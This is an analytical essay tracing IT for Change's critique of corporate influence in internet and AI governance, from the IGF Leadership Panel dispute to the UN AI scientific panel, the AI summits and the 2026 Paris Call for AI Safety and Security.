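The Just Net Coalition and 15 other organisations, including IT for Change, wrote to him in March 2021 asking him to drop the plan. More than 170 groups had endorsed their letter by the next day. The signatories objected to equal seats on a body with a role in policy, which they regarded as enhanced cooperation "in camouflage", though they had no objection to equal seats on the committee that plans the IGF's annual programme. They also feared that depending on private money would give technology companies even more influence over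 the body.

The signatories had good evidence that the body would have some role in policy. The panel of experts behind the plan had wanted it to "incubate policies and norms" and form groups to draft proposals for governments. But passing recommendations to decision-makers is different from making the decisions. The signatories' claim that the body would rise to the "apex" of global digital governance was a prediction that it would take advantage of the absence of a UN agency.

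The signatories had less evidence about money. In the main text of the letter, they stated without qualification that the new body would "rely largely on private (i.e. corporate) funding". They were more careful in the annex, writing that "all indications are" that the focus was on private funding; ALAI's *Opposition to a Big Tech dominated body for global digital governance* reproduces the whole text. They admitted that they could find no document on what the fundraising discussions had produced. They also wrote that a working paper by members of the IGF's planning committee contained "more than a hint" of paying for a seat. The sentence they quoted suggests that senior members might have more incentive to fund the IGF's secretariat, "without making this a requirement at all". This is a reasonable ground for worry about influence, but not evidence that anyone planned to sell seats. IT for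 Change's *Over 170 Civil Society Groups Worldwide Oppose Plans* was no more cautious, and called it "but obvious" that large technology companies would dominate.

### The Leadership Panel

The UN went ahead with an IGF Leadership Panel later that year. In November 2021 Singh, representing IT for Change and the Just Net Coalition, and Milton Mueller, representing the Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech, asked the Secretary-General to reverse the decision. They argued that the panel went against the IGF's purpose and would weaken the forum. They also urged civil society and technical groups not to nominate anyone.

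The partnership was unusual because Mueller distrusts the authority over policy that Singh wants governments to have. They could agree that the IGF should remain an open forum without a high-level group above it, but they could hardly have agreed on who should make policy instead.

Evan Leibovitch, a Canadian who followed internet governance from a distance, called the appeal "highly ignorable" because it rejected the UN's reform without offering another (Leibovitch, 2021, *Seeking roll back of the IGF Leadership Panel*). He wrote that the IGF had had more than a decade to find a form of governance that neither industry nor states controlled, and had preferred to talk. He was not sure that the panel was a good idea either.

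Singh answered this criticism two days later on another mailing list, in a message signed "parminder". In *Seeking roll back of the IGF Leadership Panel* (parminder, 2021), he called the demand for alternatives a distraction from a specific bad decision. He said he had been offering alternatives "almost every six months" for years. He also said that an overwhelming number of responses to a UN public consultation opposed this kind of structure. One civil society attempt to choose nominees had just collapsed for lack of interest, although his own group had boycotted it.

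People can fairly oppose a new committee without redesigning the whole system, and ignoring a consultation is a fault in a body that claims to represent stakeholders. But Leibovitch's complaint does point to a drawback of the alliance, because Singh had a detailed alternative and could not put it in a letter that Mueller would sign.

The Secretary-General appointed the panel in 2022, with Vint Cerf, a Google vice-president and one of the internet's original designers, as its chair. His appointment gave some support to those who had warned of corporate influence. Their larger fear, that the panel would become the main maker of global digital policy, has not come true. The panel has published general principles and promoted the IGF, while governments themselves negotiated and adopted the UN's Global Digital Compact in 2024.

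### The 2025 review

In December 2025 the General Assembly completed its twenty-year review of WSIS and made the IGF permanent, but enhanced cooperation still has no UN body of its own. IT for Change, which had also put forward proposals on AI, complained that the review did not set up an intergovernmental dialogue on corporate power. Such a dialogue would have been far less than the treaty-making agency Singh had asked for in 2016.

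## How has the critique been applied to AI governance?

Parminder Jeet Singh extended the critique to AI in his December 2016 paper proposing a UN agency for digital policy. He wrote that AI had reached the general public only that year. He noted that even the programmer could not explain why an AI system produced a given result, and he cited a British parliamentary committee that wanted its government to act at once. But no UN body was dealing with these questions, and the world was "perhaps left to look up to" the Partnership on AI, which the largest technology companies had just set up.

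The Partnership's declared aims were to study AI, write best practices for it, improve public understanding, and host open discussion of its effects on society. Singh asked whether this was not "an international public policy function" that belonged to democratic institutions. His point is convincing for best practices, because where governments have made no rules, a code of practice can become the standard everyone follows, and the companies that wrote it will have decided what is acceptable. It is not convincing for the other aims, since a company needs no public authority to explain a technology or hold a meeting about it.

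The Partnership on AI is now a non-profit organisation whose partners include universities, media organisations and civil society groups. In 2023 it chaired a discussion at Bletchley Park, where the British government held the first of a series of international AI summits, and afterwards it welcomed efforts to align voluntary commitments across borders. Its wider membership addresses the complaint that companies were talking only to each other, but Singh's main objection was that no public body was doing the job.

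The Frontier Model Forum is closer to what Singh had in mind. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created it to share safety information and improve best practices, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). Singh's question applies to the forum with little change, but IT for Change has said little, if anything, about it under its own name.

### Who should sit on the UN's scientific panel?

In September 2024, governments agreed to create two UN bodies for AI as part of the Global Digital Compact. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance would give governments and others a place to discuss policy.

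Five members of the Global Digital Justice Forum sent the UN a joint submission on the design of both bodies in February 2025. They were IT for Change, the Association for Progressive Communications, Global Partners Digital, Derechos Digitales and Media Monitoring Africa. They wanted a panel of at most 50 people, ten from each of the UN's five regions. According to IT for Change's *Global Digital Justice Forum’s Submission to the UN Survey*, they also wanted to keep "industry-backed stakeholders" off the panel, though it could consult companies, and to let donors fund its work without any influence over its mandate, agenda or decisions.

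The General Assembly settled the design on 26 August 2025 after several months of negotiation, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*. The five groups got part of what they wanted:

| What the five groups asked for | What the UN did |
|---|---|
| At most 50 members, ten from each UN region | Appointed 40 members, with a general requirement of geographical and gender balance |
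| No industry-backed members | Appointed some people from the private sector and required members to disclose conflicts of interest |
| Consultation with companies from outside | Allowed the panel to consult external experts informally |
| Funding that gives donors no influence | Encouraged voluntary contributions, including from the private sector, in an early draft |
| A Dialogue within or alongside existing processes | Held the first Dialogue alongside the WSIS Forum |

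Ten seats for each region would have given 30 of the 50 seats to Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean, which contain most of the developing world. The looser requirement of balance does not guarantee them that majority. But the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires one of the panel's two co-chairs to come from a developing country.

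The groups' clearest defeat was over industry membership. Some members came from the private sector, according to Leila Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington. The Assembly had more than 2,600 candidates for 40 places, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, so it probably could have filled them without anyone from a company. However, no company holds a seat, because members serve in a personal capacity. They must also disclose conflicts of interest, as Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus* explains, but disclosure alone does not stop a member who works for an AI developer from judging evidence about that developer's products.

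Singh's argument against giving companies an equal part in policy-making does not quite justify excluding them here, because the panel assesses evidence and makes no policy. The better reason is conflict of interest, which is also the reason for keeping a drug company's staff off a committee that reviews its trials. "Industry-backed" is also a very broad term, and it would rule out many university computer scientists if it covered everyone whose research a technology company had helped to fund.

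The request to house the Dialogue in existing processes is compatible with Singh's call for a new agency if the Dialogue is just a place to talk, although it looks like a retreat. Combining events also helps small organisations, which can more easily afford to attend one than two. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, in the same week as the WSIS Forum (Association for Progressive Communications, *Pushing for grounded and inclusive action at the WSIS Forum*, 2026). But this arrangement leaves governments without a place to make policy together. The five groups warned the UN not to use either body to delay regulation. They also wanted mechanisms to turn recommendations into enforceable rules, which a discussion forum cannot supply.

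### What business and ARTICLE 19 wanted

The International Chamber of Commerce commented on an early draft of the resolution clause by clause. It welcomed having panel members disclose their interests and serve in a personal capacity, but it wanted the panel to be explicitly multistakeholder and to include scientists from companies. It also wanted to limit the panel to summarising existing knowledge, including work by the OECD and national AI safety institutes, and asked what the draft meant by "model biases".

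The ICC's comments on the Dialogue revived the old dispute over enhanced cooperation. The draft had called the Dialogue an "intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder platform". The ICC objected that this might suggest separate discussions for governments, and preferred a single platform for "governments and all relevant stakeholders". It also supported non-binding outcomes, so that participants could exchange good practice without negotiating over wording. Singh had wanted almost the reverse, with governments negotiating rules. The ICC's version would probably produce a more relaxed conversation, but companies could ignore its outcomes.

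ARTICLE 19, a human rights organisation that works on freedom of expression, also asked for a multistakeholder model, for different reasons. At a UN consultation on 18 February 2025, Oosterlinck (2025), in *Informal consultations with stakeholders*, said that all stakeholders, especially human rights groups and the communities AI affects most, must be able to "meaningfully participate in decision-making". Including all stakeholders would also include companies, however. Oosterlinck also wanted the panel and the Dialogue to examine the concentration of computing power, data, expertise and money. ARTICLE 19 therefore shares much of IT for Change's diagnosis but would give non-governmental groups a larger part in decisions. It also asked for a panel free from political influence, which is sensible when governments appoint the members.

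### Can the panel do without company scientists?

The ICC's best argument is that much of the expertise on AI lies in the private sector. *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026) cites Stanford University figures showing that industry produced more than 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2025. Company scientists choose the training methods, run the first tests and see failures that the public may never hear about. Without them, a panel might misread the evidence or spend a year assessing models that developers have already replaced.

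The five groups proposed that the panel consult companies without giving them seats. The panel would lose little access to information, because an employee who joins in a personal capacity normally still owes the employer confidentiality and cannot hand over unpublished test results. To get those results, the panel would need the company's agreement or governments would have to require disclosure by law, and neither depends on having the company's staff on the panel.

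Consultation is a poorer way to get experts' judgement. Someone who has trained a very large model may see at once that a published test is too easy, or that an alarming result comes from a mistake in the set-up. This knowledge is most useful while members are arguing over a draft, but outsiders may not see it until it is nearly finished. The panel could get much of the benefit by recruiting scientists who have left the companies, or by letting current employees advise its working groups without approving the conclusions. Former employees may still own shares, so they would need conflict-of-interest rules too.

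Expertise in building models also covers only part of the panel's work, which includes AI's effects on society. A developer has no special insight into how a hiring system affects job seekers in Lagos. The objection therefore supports early and regular access to company scientists on technical questions, but not the ICC's further request for equitable representation of all sectors in the working groups.

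### The summits and voluntary commitments

IT for Change has taken part in the AI summits and has said little against them in its own name. Before the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, it joined three consultations organised by the chairs of the summit's working groups. During the summit it held a round table in New Delhi on the conditions AI systems should meet to be compatible with human rights and social justice. It also co-hosted a closed-door "multistakeholder dialogue" with the Australian government and others. It listed the participants as governments, public interest technologists, civil society and academics, but not companies. Anita Gurumurthy spoke on a panel about a multilateral agreement to enforce "red lines", or limits on what anyone may do with AI.

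Other groups criticised the summit more bluntly. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*, reported that critics complained of corporate capture and said civil society had been kept out. Derechos Digitales (2026), one of IT for Change's partners in the 2025 submission, concluded that the summit's main outcome favoured the agendas and businesses of the large technology companies.

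Some of the summits' critics want to repair the multistakeholder model. The Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies and human rights groups, published *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), by four authors from its staff and an Indian university centre. The four compared the summits to trade shows and wrote that civil society groups speak at more and more sessions but still have little part in setting the agenda or making decisions. In New Delhi, the organisers did not let these groups attend on the day the prime minister spoke.

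Hickok and her co-authors argued that the summits lacked a secretariat, a way to track commitments and a clear procedure for using outside contributions. They also wanted governments, companies and civil society to deliberate together on an equal footing. IT for Change opposes equal footing when participants are making policy. But company executives already have the attention of heads of government at these events, so shared sessions might help civil society more than they help companies.

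In May 2026, the Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition that includes IT for Change, declared in *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that approaches relying on voluntary safety commitments "have failed", citing growing evidence of harm from AI. This evidence doesn't prove that the commitments failed, since there might have been more harm without them. The coalition proposes an independent mechanism to carry out mandatory risk assessments of high-risk systems before release and audit them afterward. This addresses the main weakness of voluntary commitments, which is that a company can drop them when they become expensive.

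### What IT for Change and its allies asked for

IT for Change had made its most ambitious proposals a few months earlier, at the UN's 2025 review of WSIS. It called for an international AI constitution based on "global democracy" and a Global Technology Assessment Mechanism to govern all emerging technologies. Technology assessment usually means studying a technology's likely effects before it spreads, so a mechanism that also governs would need much more power. In Bot Populi, IT for Change called these proposals "common sense" but did not explain who would write the constitution or how anyone would enforce it. The proposals are much less detailed than Singh's plan for a UN agency.

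On 3 July 2026, just before the first Global Dialogue, the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) set out five demands:

- End "AI extractivism", in which poorer countries supply labour, minerals, land, energy and water for AI but have little power to shape it or benefit from it.
- Apply the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which comes from environmental agreements and places greater obligations on richer countries.
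- Address the impunity of companies throughout the supply chains for data and AI.
- Design rules for data that make the world more equal.
- Invest in global public computing power.

None of these demands is about who sits on which committee, which is an important change from the internet dispute. The two coalitions complained that a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity, and that the many AI summits had failed to tackle such problems. A government could have the only vote on AI policy and still depend on a foreign company for the computers that run its hospitals.

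The coalitions have also asked for more multistakeholder participation. In its May submission, the Global Digital Justice Forum asked for non-governmental participants to get at least half the speaking time at the Dialogue, and for an advisory group through which all stakeholders could "weigh in on the key outcomes". That goes further than the equal seats on the IGF's planning committee that the Just Net Coalition accepted in 2021, though it does not amount to a vote.

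In July 2026, IT for Change signed a letter that is harder to reconcile with its critique. In ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin*, it and more than 30 other organisations complained that civil society and universities had no meaningful representation on the ITU's new AI for Good Global Commission. The signatories praised the multistakeholder model as a defining principle of internet governance established by WSIS, and called governments and industry "indispensable participants". They asked for places on the commission because they considered consultation insufficient.

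The letter is partly compatible with Singh's reading of WSIS, because it describes stakeholders as taking part according to their "respective roles and responsibilities". The signatories also asked the ITU to explain the commission's role, so they were not clearly asking for a vote on policy. Groups often sign joint letters whose wording they would not have chosen. Even so, IT for Change seems willing to ask for civil society seats on a body once companies and governments have them.

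### A test case: the Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, can be used to test the critique because governments and companies both signed it. The following predictions are based on Singh's argument and are not IT for Change's own. If Singh is right, companies should appear as partners in making the rules, and their duties should be loosely worded. The text should omit subjects that threaten their business, and most developing countries should be absent.

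The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, and four research and civil society organisations that signed on the day. The list remained open. A copy published the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI. Almost all developing countries are missing from both lists, as one would expect from the critique.

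The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also treats companies as partners. In it, policy makers, researchers and developers jointly commit to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models. The call argues that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. That is true, but governments can need a company's cooperation without giving it an equal say in the rules.

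The evidence on loose wording is mixed. Developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in keeping with existing practices. The signatories set no common risk limits, and CeSIA, a French safety group, said the text lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). But developers also make a fairly specific, though voluntary, promise to have ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.

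The passage on safety standards counts against the critique. The signatories commit to comply strictly with standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", under those authorities' oversight. This leaves the final decision with public bodies, much as Singh wanted, and gives companies no veto. Authorities could still recognise standards that the companies wrote.

The prediction about missing subjects is more accurate. The declaration contains nothing on tax, market concentration, working conditions or who profits from data. But it calls for clear legal responsibility for large-scale damage, which could cost developers a great deal, although one stated aim is to give them legal certainty.

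Even the predictions that came true do not show that the companies caused the weaknesses. Hickok and her co-authors criticised the New Delhi summit declaration, which more than 90 countries signed, for relying on voluntary commitments with no mechanism to track them. Governments can evidently write a weak text even when no companies sign it.

Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign the Paris Call, although the US Treasury secretary joined the discussions. Binding law could apply to Google and Meta without their consent in the countries that adopted it. But an international treaty would bind the United States and China only if they agreed to it.
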